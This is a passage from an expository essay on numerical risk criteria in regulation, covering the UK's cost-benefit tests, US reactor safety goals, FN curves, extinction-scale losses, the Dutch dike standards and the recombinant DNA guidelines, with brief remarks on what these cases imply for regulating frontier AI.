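The valve costs £400,000, about 2.2 times its benefit. Few regulators would call that grossly disproportionate, so the company must fit it. The risk is still in the tolerable band, so the company then has to consider the next measure, a sealed underground vault that would cost £5 million. Even if the vault removed all the remaining risk, it would prevent only 0.03 deaths in thirty years, worth £60,000. The cost is more than eighty times the benefit, so the company can leave the vault out.

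English law sets no ratio of cost to benefit at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Safety engineers often use a factor between two and ten, with higher factors for higher risks. The result also depends on the estimate of the risk. If the company's analysts estimated that the chance of a release was ten times lower, both with and without the valve, the valve would cost 22 times its benefit and the company could argue against it.

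HSE limits this kind of argument by starting from established good practice, whatever the estimated risk. If well-run plants of this type have two valves, the company must fit the second one or do something equally effective. Similarly, a factory must keep the guard on a machine even if someone uses the machine for only a minute. HSE accepts that new hazards may have no established practice to copy. The decision then depends much more on the risk estimate, which is also likely to be less reliable.

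### The American reactor goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also compared the risks of nuclear reactors with risks people already run, but allowed reactors only a tiny fraction of them. It adopted two safety goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

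At the time, accidents killed about one American in 2,000 each year and cancer about one in 500. The goals allowed 0.1 per cent of each rate, or a yearly risk of one in 2 million for quick deaths and one in 500,000 for cancer deaths. The Commission chose that fraction because it judged the risk small enough for a plant's neighbours to ignore, a judgement that science alone could not settle.

An engineer can't easily design a pump to meet a cancer rate. To test a plant directly against the goals, analysts would have to model the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation for every possible accident. The agency therefore adopted two simpler limits. Serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can escape should happen less than once in 100,000.

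Suppose a large early release would quickly kill 3 per cent of the people within a mile. At one release in 100,000 years, each person's yearly risk of death would be about one in 3.3 million, which meets the first goal. Suppose also that core damage would on average cause fatal cancer in 0.4 per cent of the people within ten miles. At one case in 10,000 years, each person's yearly risk would be one in 2.5 million, a fifth of what the second goal allows. Engineers can then use fault trees and event trees to check a design against the simpler limits.

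The goals protect individuals near a plant, but they do not account for the total number of reactors or the loss of homes and land. A hundred reactors that only just met the core-damage limit would together have about one damaged core a century. Radiation from the Fukushima accident killed nobody quickly, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. A plant could meet both goals and still present a substantial risk of that kind of disaster.

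### One large accident or many small ones

An individual limit also does not account for how many people an accident would kill at once. If each of a plant's neighbours has a yearly risk of one in a million, they could die one at a time over centuries or all in a single accident. Societal risk is the danger of many deaths in one event.

Many people think one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. A large accident can destroy a whole community, along with the relatives and neighbours who would otherwise have looked after the survivors. It can also overwhelm hospitals and bring down governments. But each death is as great a loss to the victim and the family either way. Safety budgets are limited, so a regulator that gives extra weight to large accidents will prevent fewer small ones, and more people may die in total.

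One way to express the extra weight is to raise the number of deaths, N, to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as nearly 4,000 separate deaths, and with a power of 2 it counts as much as a million.

Slovic and colleagues doubted that any such formula could work, and cited the reaction to Three Mile Island. They asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. The grief the women expected depended on the number of deaths, but their worry, and the effort they wanted put into preventing a repeat, depended on whether the accident revealed a wider danger. A bus skidding on ice reveals little about other buses, but a design fault in the steering of a new car affects every car of that model. In a second study, 78 students rated 30 hazards, supposing in each case that an accident had killed one or two people. The more an accident seemed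 to be a sign of worse to come, the more serious they thought it, with a correlation of 0.94.

Slovic and colleagues concluded that formulas based only on the number of deaths (N) should not guide policy. Their evidence, from two small groups of people, is weak, and what alarms people isn't necessarily what a regulator should prevent. But they are right that what an accident reveals about future risk matters. An accident that exposes a flaw in thousands of machines is a reason to spend more on prevention, even if it killed nobody.

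Regulators usually express societal risk with a frequency-number curve, or FN curve. For each number N, analysts add up the yearly chances of all accidents that would kill N or more people, and plot the total against N. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and a plant fails if its curve rises above the limit at any point. Both axes go up in multiples of ten. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if the limit has a slope of −1, and a hundred times rarer if the slope is −2.

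HSE fixes one point on such a graph. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the chemical and oil installations on Canvey Island in the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from these installations to be just tolerable after improvements, so the limit is itself a revealed preference, based on a single political decision.

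Suppose the town's plant could have three kinds of accident: one that kills 5 people once in 1,000 years, one that kills 50 once in 20,000 years, and one that kills 500 once in 100,000 years. The table compares the plant with two limits that both pass through HSE's point.

| Deaths in one accident | The plant, per year | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 in 940 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
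| 50 or more | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The plant passes the first limit but fails the second, because its worst accident is five times as frequent as the second allows. A plant whose only possible accident killed five people once in a century would fail the first and pass the second. Each plant's result changes only because the slope does, and the choice of slope depends on how much worse the council thinks a large accident is than a small one. Dutch guidelines for chemical sites have used the steeper slope.

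### Losses without an upper limit

None of these tools works well for a harm that could kill everyone. Suppose an AI system had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing human extinction. Each person's risk would be at HSE's limit for the public, and so just tolerable, but the chance of extinction within a century would be about 1 per cent. At one in a million a year, which HSE considers broadly acceptable for an individual, the expected toll would still be about 8,000 deaths a year.

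The FN curve has the opposite fault. Extending the gentler limit from 50 deaths to 8 billion would allow such an event at most about once in 800 billion years, more than 50 times the age of the universe. No test or model could show that a technology met that limit. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, so its guidance doesn't support extending the line this far.

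Some people go further and treat extinction as an infinite loss, because it would also prevent every future life. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so any probability above zero makes it infinite. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction then counts as much as a one-in-two chance, and a safeguard that halves the danger achieves nothing, since half of infinity is still infinity. On this view no safeguard could be too expensive, and even giving up the technology leaves an infinite expected loss, because people might one day need it to survive a pandemic or an asteroid.

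The simplest reply is to put a finite value on the loss. At the $10 million per life that US agencies typically use, 8 billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would then be worth $80 billion a year, a large sum but one that governments can compare with other spending. The bound is hard to choose, though. If analysts also counted 100 trillion possible future people, the same safeguard would be worth about $1 quadrillion a year, several times what the whole world produces. Whether to count them is a dispute about values, the kind that Cremer and Kemp want citizens to settle. Valuing extinction this way also stretches the $10 million figure well beyond its evidence, which comes mostly from what people will pay or accept for small changes in their own risk. Laws that define an AI catastrophe by a minimum number of deaths don't help with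 choosing a bound, because they set no maximum.

Another reply is to ignore any probability below some floor, such as one in a million a year, as people do when they cross a road or boil a kettle. But dividing a risk into parts can easily bring each part below the floor. A thousand laboratories, each with an annual risk just below one in a million, would together run a risk of almost one in 1,000 a year, yet all of them would be exempt. The regulator can fix this by applying the floor to the total, if it knows about all the laboratories.

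A floor also requires estimates that are accurate at very low probabilities. Physicists' arguments about colliders imply a minute chance of disaster, but the chance that an unusual argument contains a mistake may be greater than the floor. A floor may be of little use for AI anyway. The 272 experts surveyed in 2025 mostly gave average chances of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Their definition of catastrophe included outcomes far less severe than extinction, but 10 per cent is still far above any plausible floor.

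The remaining option is prohibition. HSE accepts that some consequences may be too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", but the bans it cites are more modest. Britain prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain, and it bans pottery glazes containing lead in a form that readily poisons people. Manufacturers had safer alternatives, so these bans cost little. Inspectors can also test a glaze for lead.

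A ban on a technology with large benefits and no substitute would mean giving up far more, and it would protect people only if other countries enforced it too. A legislature would also have to name the activities that might cause extinction, since forbidding extinction itself would be useless. Unless it banned every activity that carried any risk, as the American law did with the dye, it would have to estimate which ones were dangerous enough to ban.

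## From a tolerated flood risk to the height of a dike

On 1 February 1953, a storm drove the North Sea through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands. Within three weeks, the government appointed a committee of engineers to work out how to protect the flooded areas. The Delta Committee (1962) counted 1,835 deaths, more than 72,000 evacuees and about 500 breaches. The minister had also asked it what water level the dikes along the rest of the coast should withstand, so the committee had to turn a tolerated flood risk into a figure that builders could use.

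### Why the last flood was a poor guide

The committee asked for help from the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, where the mathematician David van Dantzig took on the economic side of the problem. Van Dantzig (1956) recalls in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* that engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood yet observed at the spot. Anyone can check whether a dike meets this rule, but the rule protects people only against floods no higher than those already observed. At Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, the highest flood recorded before 1953 was 3.28 metres above the Dutch reference level (roughly mean sea level). The 1953 flood reached 3.85 metres.

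Even that flood could have been worse. The storm added 3.04 metres to a high tide of 0.81 metres. A few hours earlier it had been adding 3.30 metres, and the highest tide predicted for that winter's storm season was 1.25 metres. If the larger surge had coincided with the highest tide, the water would have stood about 70 centimetres higher. Meteorologists thought a storm could conceivably add 5 metres.

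The Delta Committee concluded that nobody could name a highest possible flood. In 1939, however, the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder had found from tide records that the yearly chance of the sea exceeding a given level falls by a constant factor with each equal increase in height. At Hook of Holland, the chance falls tenfold for about every 76 centimetres. Since every dike leaves some chance of a flood, the committee had to decide how large a chance to accept.

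### Van Dantzig's calculation

A higher dike costs more to build but makes floods rarer. Van Dantzig looked for the height at which the building cost and the expected flood losses add up to the least. The simplest version of his calculation uses six quantities (some of the letters here differ from his):

- X, the number of metres by which the state raises the dike;
- I, the cost of each extra metre;
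- p₀, the yearly chance that the sea exceeds the dike at its present height;
- a, a measure of how fast that chance falls as the dike rises;
- V, the value of everything a flood would destroy;
- d, the yearly discount rate, which determines how much a future loss counts today.

After the work, the yearly chance of a flood is p₀·e^(−aX). Van Dantzig assumed that any flood destroys everything behind the dike and that the country repairs the dike within a year. The expected loss each year is then V times that chance. He treated the problem as one of insurance, in which the state sets aside a fund large enough for the interest to cover the expected loss every year. At a rate of d, the fund has to be 1/d times the yearly loss. The total cost is therefore

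I·X + (V/d)·p₀·e^(−aX)

The first part grows as the dike rises and the second part shrinks. One more metre adds I to the first part, while the second part falls at a rate of a·(V/d)·p₀·e^(−aX) per metre. The total is lowest where these two are equal, because beyond that point each extra centimetre costs more than it saves. Solving for X gives

X = (1/a)·ln(a·p₀·V/(d·I))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting this X back into the formula for the yearly chance of a flood gives d·I/(a·V). The starting chance, p₀, has dropped out. Two polders (areas of low land enclosed by dikes) with the same costs and the same property should therefore end up equally safe, even if one of them starts with much worse dikes.

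This example uses invented round numbers. The sea exceeds the present dike once in 100 years, a is 3 per metre, each metre costs €100 million, a flood would destroy €20 billion, and the discount rate is 2 per cent. The expression inside the logarithm is 300, so the state should raise the dike by 1.90 metres, which leaves a yearly chance of flooding of 1 in 30,000. The last centimetre costs €1 million and saves €1 million in expected losses. The table shows the effect of changing V or d.

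| Inputs | Raise the dike by | Yearly chance of a flood that remains |
|---|---|---|
| V = €20 billion, d = 2% | 1.90 m | 1 in 30,000 |
| V = €200 billion, d = 2% | 2.67 m | 1 in 300,000 |
| V = €2 billion, d = 2% | 1.13 m | 1 in 3,000 |
| V = €20 billion, d = 1% | 2.13 m | 1 in 60,000 |
| V = €20 billion, d = 5.5% | 1.56 m | 1 in 11,000 |

The dike's height rises slowly with V because it depends on V only through a logarithm. A hundredfold increase in V, from €2 billion to €200 billion, adds only about a metre and a half. But the same increase makes a flood a hundred times less likely, so the people behind the dike should care about a dispute over V, even if an engineer may not care much about it.

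Tide records provide p₀ and a, and contractors can estimate I. Choosing V and d also requires value judgements. V depends on how much weight to give to deaths and disruption, and d on how much to care about people in the future. A loss of €100 a century from now counts as about €14 today when d is 2 per cent, but less than 50 cents when d is 5.5 per cent. Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one arbitrary moment.

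His fuller model also allowed for growing national wealth and for dikes sinking relative to the sea by perhaps 70 centimetres a century. Many inputs were uncertain. When he gave them all their most pessimistic reasonable values, the best height for the dikes of central Holland was 6.73 metres, while more plausible combinations gave about 6 metres. He admitted that even choosing "best estimates" was rather arbitrary and already involved making part of the political decision.

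### Counting the dead

Van Dantzig did not want to put a price on a life. He considered basing a figure on what the state already spent to save lives, for example by guarding railway crossings. But the state spent heavily on a few dangers that caught the public's imagination and refused small sums that would have saved many lives elsewhere. He thought an average of such decisions would make a poor norm.

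Van Dantzig then tried doubling V, which for the 1953 flood would value the deaths at as much as all the material damage. He put this at about 100,000 guilders a death, but his figures of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage and 1,800 deaths imply about a million. He thought 100,000 guilders was already far more than anyone would accept as a general norm. But any acceptable sum would barely change the dike's height, and he saw no sense in raising a dike by one centimetre to account for human lives.

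In the end he proposed multiplying V by a more or less arbitrary factor to cover deaths, disease, disorganisation and shock. He wanted the responsible authorities to choose the factor, because it could not be derived from mathematics or economics. In the example above, a factor of two would raise the dike by 23 centimetres.

Dutch analysts have since become less reluctant to put a price on a death. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016), the calculations behind the present standards value a death at €6.7 million and add €12,500 for each person whose neighbourhood floods. They also use a discount rate of 5.5 per cent, so a death a century from now counts for very little compared with one this year.

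### Five metres at Hook of Holland

The Delta Committee valued the losses from a flood of central Holland at 24.2 billion guilders and used a discount rate of 1.5 per cent in its own calculation. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* reports the result as a best dike height of 5.83 metres and a 1 in 125,000 chance of flooding each year. The Netherlands adopted as its standard for central Holland a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, which the committee put at 5 metres at Hook of Holland.

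The probability set by the standard is more than ten times the calculated optimum, but the two figures describe different events. The optimum is the chance of a flood, assuming the dike fails as soon as the water reaches a critical height. The standard is the chance that the water exceeds the design level, and the Delta Committee required a dike to still be completely safe at that level. Builders therefore had to allow for waves, gusts and settling ground on top of the 5 metres, and a dike built this way could survive somewhat higher water. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection thinks the chance of a flood behind such dikes may have been close to 1 in 100,000.

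The committee based the 5 metres on what a slightly worse storm could do and used the economic formula only as a check, concluding that anything below 4.5 metres would certainly be too low. It also asked whether the country could afford the work. Protecting the south-west would cost 2.0 to 2.2 billion guilders over 20 to 25 years, or less than half a per cent of national expenditure each year. I find the three arguments together more convincing than the formula alone, because they have different weaknesses.

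The committee accepted a higher chance of flooding where a flood would do less harm. In the south-west, where dikes enclose smaller areas, it set the design level about 30 centimetres lower, at a yearly chance of about 1 in 4,000. It recommended damming several sea-arms (the inlets between the islands) instead of raising every dike along them, and parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958 to carry out the plan.

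Parliament later wrote the standards themselves into law. Regional water authorities, which have elected boards and raise their own taxes, manage most of the main defences, and the national public works agency manages the rest. The law requires these managers to assess every defence at least once every twelve years and report to the minister. A national inspectorate checks that they have followed the rules, and it must approve the assessment before a manager can get money from the national programme to strengthen a dike.

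### The standards since 2017

A dike can fail long before the water reaches the top. Water may seep underneath and carry sand away until the dike collapses, or a soaked slope may slide. The old standard specified a water level but not the dike's strength. When analysts estimated the chance of an actual flood, it was sometimes alarmingly high. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* cites a 2014 finding of around 1 in 100 a year as part of the reason for changing the standards.

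Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, argued that the legal standards rested on a faulty comparison of costs and benefits, and called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong". Van Dantzig's solution restored the same chance of flooding after each round of work. But as a country grows richer, a flood destroys more, so the chance should fall. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam recommends watching the expected yearly loss instead. Even the simple formula supports this, since multiplying the remaining chance, d·I/(a·V), by V gives an expected loss of d·I/a, which stays the same as V grows.

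Since 1 January 2017, the law has set a maximum yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of dike. Officials derived these limits in three steps. First, nobody who lives behind a main defence should face a yearly risk of death by flooding above 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the most that Britain's HSE would allow for a member of the public. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection calculates this risk as

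chance of a flood × share of people it would kill × share who have not left in time

A flood in a large, deep polder would kill about 1 per cent of the people there. If nobody could leave in time, the dike would have to keep the yearly chance of flooding to at most 1 in 1,000. A small, deep polder fills faster, so a flood might kill 10 per cent, and the limit would be 1 in 10,000. If 90 per cent of the people could leave beforehand, both limits would be ten times higher.

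Second, officials compared costs and benefits, using the population and economy expected in 2050, and adopted the result wherever it was stricter than the limit for individuals. The individual limit still determines the standard for about a third of the stretches. Third, they examined the danger of many deaths in one flood and took it into account for six stretches in the south-west.

The individual limit changed the purpose of the system as well as how its standards are calculated. A cost-benefit calculation would leave a few people in a poor polder with little protection, but they now have a minimum that does not depend on the value of their property. Delta Programme's *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives* (2016) describes the minimum as applying to every resident behind a main defence, with stricter limits where a flood could kill many people or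 do great economic damage.

Each stretch also has an alert value, usually stricter than its legal limit. When the chance of flooding exceeds the alert value, the manager tells the minister and can begin preparing repairs, which may take years. With only the legal limit, the manager would get no warning until the chance of flooding had already exceeded it.

### Most stretches fell short

The first assessment under the new rules covered 237 stretches. *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport, 2023) reports that 62 per cent of them were below the legal standard at the end of 2022, and 26 per cent of all stretches were far below it.

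One weak lock or a short section of poor soil is enough for a whole stretch to fail the assessment, so the result does not mean that 62 per cent of Dutch dikes were about to give way. The managers were also using new software that could not yet calculate exact probabilities, so they sorted the stretches into broad categories, and 49 of the verdicts were provisional. The inspectorate notes that more precise calculations often show a dike to be stronger than expected. The standards describe what the country needs by 2050, the deadline for meeting them.

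In the *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2023), the minister told parliament that nearly 2,000 of about 3,500 kilometres of flood defences would need work, up from an earlier estimate of 1,500. The dunes on the North Sea coast met the standard almost everywhere, while many river dikes fell far short. An earlier programme had lowered river levels by giving the rivers more room, which mainly solved the problem of dikes that were too low, but many of those dikes turned out to be too weak as well. The work will cost roughly €24 billion, with a wide margin of error, and the existing agreement between the government and the water authorities provides about €12.6 billion for the main programme.

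### Conditions for a numerical criterion

The Delta Committee had a century of water-level measurements from Hook of Holland, but even that record was far too short to establish a 1-in-10,000 event directly. The committee had to extend the curve well beyond the data, much as toxicologists do when they estimate the effects of low doses, and several curves fitted the measurements. The Mathematical Centre would say only that 5 metres was a "not entirely unacceptable" estimate, though rather low.

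They also understood the mechanism well enough to know what a safeguard would achieve. If the sea rises above a dike, the land floods, and making the dike 76 centimetres higher makes that about ten times less likely. Their understanding was incomplete, as the weak river dikes showed, but they could correct it by drilling into the soil and testing samples.

One state, the Netherlands, was responsible for managing almost all of the flood risk. It could tax the people it protected, decide how much risk they should run and order the work. It has much less control outside its borders. A breach in a German dike on the Rhine could flood Dutch land, but the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat can only seek cooperation with its German partners.

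The sea also does not react to the dikes, whereas a computer criminal who meets a better defence looks for another way in. The sea level is rising, but not because the Dutch have built higher dikes, so a dike that makes floods ten times rarer this year will reduce them nearly as much next year.

In his calculation, Van Dantzig also assumed that the country would recover from a flood and repair the dikes. But he warned that a large enough flood could leave the country without the means to reclaim the land, and that nobody could estimate the probability or cost of that outcome.

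New technologies usually lack the measurements, and often the understanding of the mechanism. A state was responsible for the first commercial reactors and their hazard did not adapt, but there was no record of core melts. Frontier AI lacks all four conditions for many of the harms people fear from it. The hardest missing piece to supply may be an equivalent of *a*, the figure for how much each extra metre of dike reduces the danger. Nobody knows by what factor another month of testing reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so a regulator cannot calculate how much testing is enough. It could still copy the alert value, the regular assessments and the rule that an inspector must approve them, because none of these depends on a century of data.

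## Safeguards graded by suspected hazard: recombinant DNA

The biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s had no equivalent of the Delta Committee's century of water-level records, because nobody had yet made the organisms they were worried about. They could not say how likely an accident was, but they still wrote rules that an inspector could check.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often from different species. In a typical experiment, they cut open a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA), insert foreign DNA, and put the loop into a host bacterium, which copies the plasmid every time it divides. The usual host was a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium with other strains that live in the human gut.

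### The call to pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object that *E. coli* grows in people's guts, and Berg postponed that step. By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs these events. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it wrote the rules that followed.

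In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other viruses.

The eleven signatories feared that altered *E. coli* would pass the new genes to other bacteria and spread them widely. They called this a "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They relied mainly on a plausible mechanism, and some evidence already counted against the worst fears about SV40, a virus that had contaminated early polio vaccine. The records of several million recipients suggested no change in cancer rates, though nobody had yet searched them thoroughly.

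The request had no legal force, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. The request was modest, since it covered only some experiments and the signatories wanted an international meeting early the next year.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 21 of them journalists, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The organisers drafted a statement during the last night, and the participants argued over it the next morning and voted by show of hands. Only four or five opposed it, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he could not support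 a text without seeing its wording.

The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk "as closely as possible". The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of risk, from minimal to high, with precautions for each, and lists a few experiments that nobody should yet attempt. The statement acknowledges that estimates of the risks would at first be "difficult and intuitive", and recommends that precautions be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improves.

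NIH used the conference's provisional statement as interim rules while an advisory committee wrote detailed guidelines. Fredrickson published the guidelines on 23 June 1976, and NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

### Matching the barriers to the experiment

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and had four levels:

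- P1: the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory;
- P2: the same, with safety cabinets for procedures likely to release droplets;
- P3: a laboratory kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flows inwards;
- P4: an isolated laboratory where scientists work through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

Biological containment uses organisms that are unlikely to survive if they escape. At the lowest level, EK1, scientists used *E. coli* K-12, a strain kept in laboratories since the 1920s that does not usually establish itself in a healthy gut. For EK2, they weakened K-12 further, for example by making it sensitive to bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and showed in laboratory tests that it would rarely survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, tests in animals and other natural settings had to show the same result.

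The committee then had to decide which barriers each experiment needed. It had no probabilities to work with, so it used features of an experiment that scientists could identify in advance. The table shows some of its choices for "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists insert a mixture of fragments from an organism's whole DNA, and two of the experiments it ruled out. It is based on Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977).

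| Source of the foreign DNA | Reason for the ranking | Barriers required |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | Nature has probably tried the combination | P1 and EK1 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | Less likely than mammals to carry viruses that infect people | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | More likely to carry such viruses | P3 and EK2 |
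| Monkeys, apes and humans | Most likely to carry such viruses, or genes that would work in people | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Smallpox virus, or the gene for botulinum toxin | The harm would be too great if containment failed | None: the experiment must wait |

Scientists could use the next lower level of containment if they removed a reason to suspect a hazard. If they purified a single fragment of bird DNA to 99 per cent and showed that it carried no harmful genes, they could use P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1.

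An inspector can measure the air pressure in a P3 laboratory, and a microbiologist can count how many weakened bacteria survive, but nobody could test whether bird DNA needed stricter treatment than frog DNA. The committee settled such matters by vote, which Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, calls "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The option of trading P4 for EK3 also relied on the assumption that one step of physical containment was equivalent to one step of biological containment, which nobody had measured. Passing an inspection therefore did not show that the requirement was right, and the same is true of the limit on the compound in the town's river and of AI safeguards tied to a system's abilities.

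The committee treated smallpox and botulinum toxin differently, ruling out experiments with them because a failure would be so serious, however unlikely it was. Singer, a biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, acknowledged that the strongest barriers might well contain such organisms.

### Why two barriers

Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed both physical and biological containment because they fail in different ways. A worker can drop a flask or ignore a rule, and a filter can tear, but any bacteria that escape are still weakened. The main risk with biological containment is that the plasmid may move into a hardier bacterium. The K-12 strain survives passage through the gut, so it could pass foreign DNA to the bacteria that live there. The guidelines therefore required plasmids that cannot transfer themselves, and advised people to avoid the work while taking antibiotics,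 which can make the gut easier for K-12 to colonise. Good laboratory practice also reduces this risk by keeping the bacteria out of people's mouths.

Suppose, with invented figures, that bacteria escape in one experiment in 1,000 and that a weakened strain survives one escape in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, bacteria escape and survive once in 10 million experiments. To do as well with physical containment alone, the laboratory would have to make escapes 10,000 times rarer.

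The two barriers are not completely independent, for much the same reason as the reactor's two pumps. A careless laboratory is more likely both to spill a culture and to let an ordinary gut strain contaminate it. If one escape in 1,000 involved a hardy contaminant that had picked up the foreign DNA, surviving escapes would be about eleven times as frequent, occurring in roughly one in 900,000 experiments.

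The second barrier also had a practical advantage. Few institutions had a P4 laboratory, but one group could develop a weakened strain and send it to everyone else, and the Asilomar participants had agreed to share improved strains freely. By January 1977 NIH had certified a few EK2 systems, but nobody had submitted an EK3 system, so shotgun experiments with adult primate DNA still required a P4 laboratory.

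### Strict first, relaxed later

The guidelines placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted weaker precautions. Containment started high and could be reduced only when "substantial relevant information" justified it.

Grading safeguards by suspected hazard makes sense if researchers can gather evidence about the hazard and the rules then change to reflect it. Both steps proved hard. The rules restricted some of the experiments that would have shown whether a hazard was real. When NIH planned a study of the risks, opponents sued in 1977 to stop it, and a federal court did not reject their case until March 1978.

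Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. They were supposed to be reviewed at least once a year, but NIH had not written a procedure for changing them. In June 1977, at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. The revised rules did not take effect until January 1979, after two public hearings and several more meetings of specialists. Fredrickson accepted some of the blame. He also thought the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection, who had a better idea of how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

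The 1979 rules lowered the required containment for most experiments, exempted those judged least hazardous, and let anyone propose further changes. NIH published each proposal at least thirty days before an open meeting, where the advisory committee heard comments and voted. An official then decided. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that NIH revised the rules about every three months from then on. By August 1982 it had exempted many more classes of experiment, lowered containment again for most of the rest, and required prior approval less often. Some of the evidence came from risk studies NIH had funded.

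No law required compliance with the rules, and federal agencies could enforce them only on the scientists they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on the subject in 1977, several of which would have covered private industry. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and from 1980 NIH instead offered companies a procedure for complying voluntarily.

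### Who was missing from the room

The Asilomar organisers were mostly researchers in the field, and they invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA experiments. Berg made the final choice of participants. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

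The researchers wrote their own rules and probably made them too strict, at least for K-12, rather than too weak, as one would expect. When a British specialist in epidemics asked which members of one panel had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, the members admitted that they had too little. Even if the rules were too strict, that doesn't answer the complaint from Science for the People, which was also about who had the right to choose.

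The organisers also mostly limited the discussion to laboratory safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, wrote that the meeting left out the genetic alteration of humans and "possible abuses of the research", and so dealt with "the means, not the ends". Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, made a similar complaint the same year. The programme did include an evening on law and ethics, at which lawyers frightened the scientists with talk of liability and told them the public would insist on a say.

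Omitting misuse limited what the safeguards could do. Containment protects against accidents, but someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would not use a weakened strain or work in a P4 laboratory. A ranking based on accidental harm also does not identify experiments that are safe to perform but whose published results would help such a person.

### The Cambridge board

Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held its first public hearing on the research the day NIH issued its guidelines. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 in July 1976 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months. It later extended the halt by three more months.

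The council also appointed a review board of residents. Talbot lists a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nurse, a physician, an engineer, a social worker, a community worker and a professor of urban policy. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. According to Cambridge Day, they ran their inquiry like a jury, meeting twice a week for four months and listening to scientists on both sides. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony.

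In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. Mayor Alfred Vellucci was unhappy. He had wanted the ban extended by 90 days and got 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, a report in the Harvard student newspaper. The council turned the recommendations into law in February. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules went beyond NIH's by giving laboratory technicians a place on the universities' safety committees and requiring safety training for the people who did the work.

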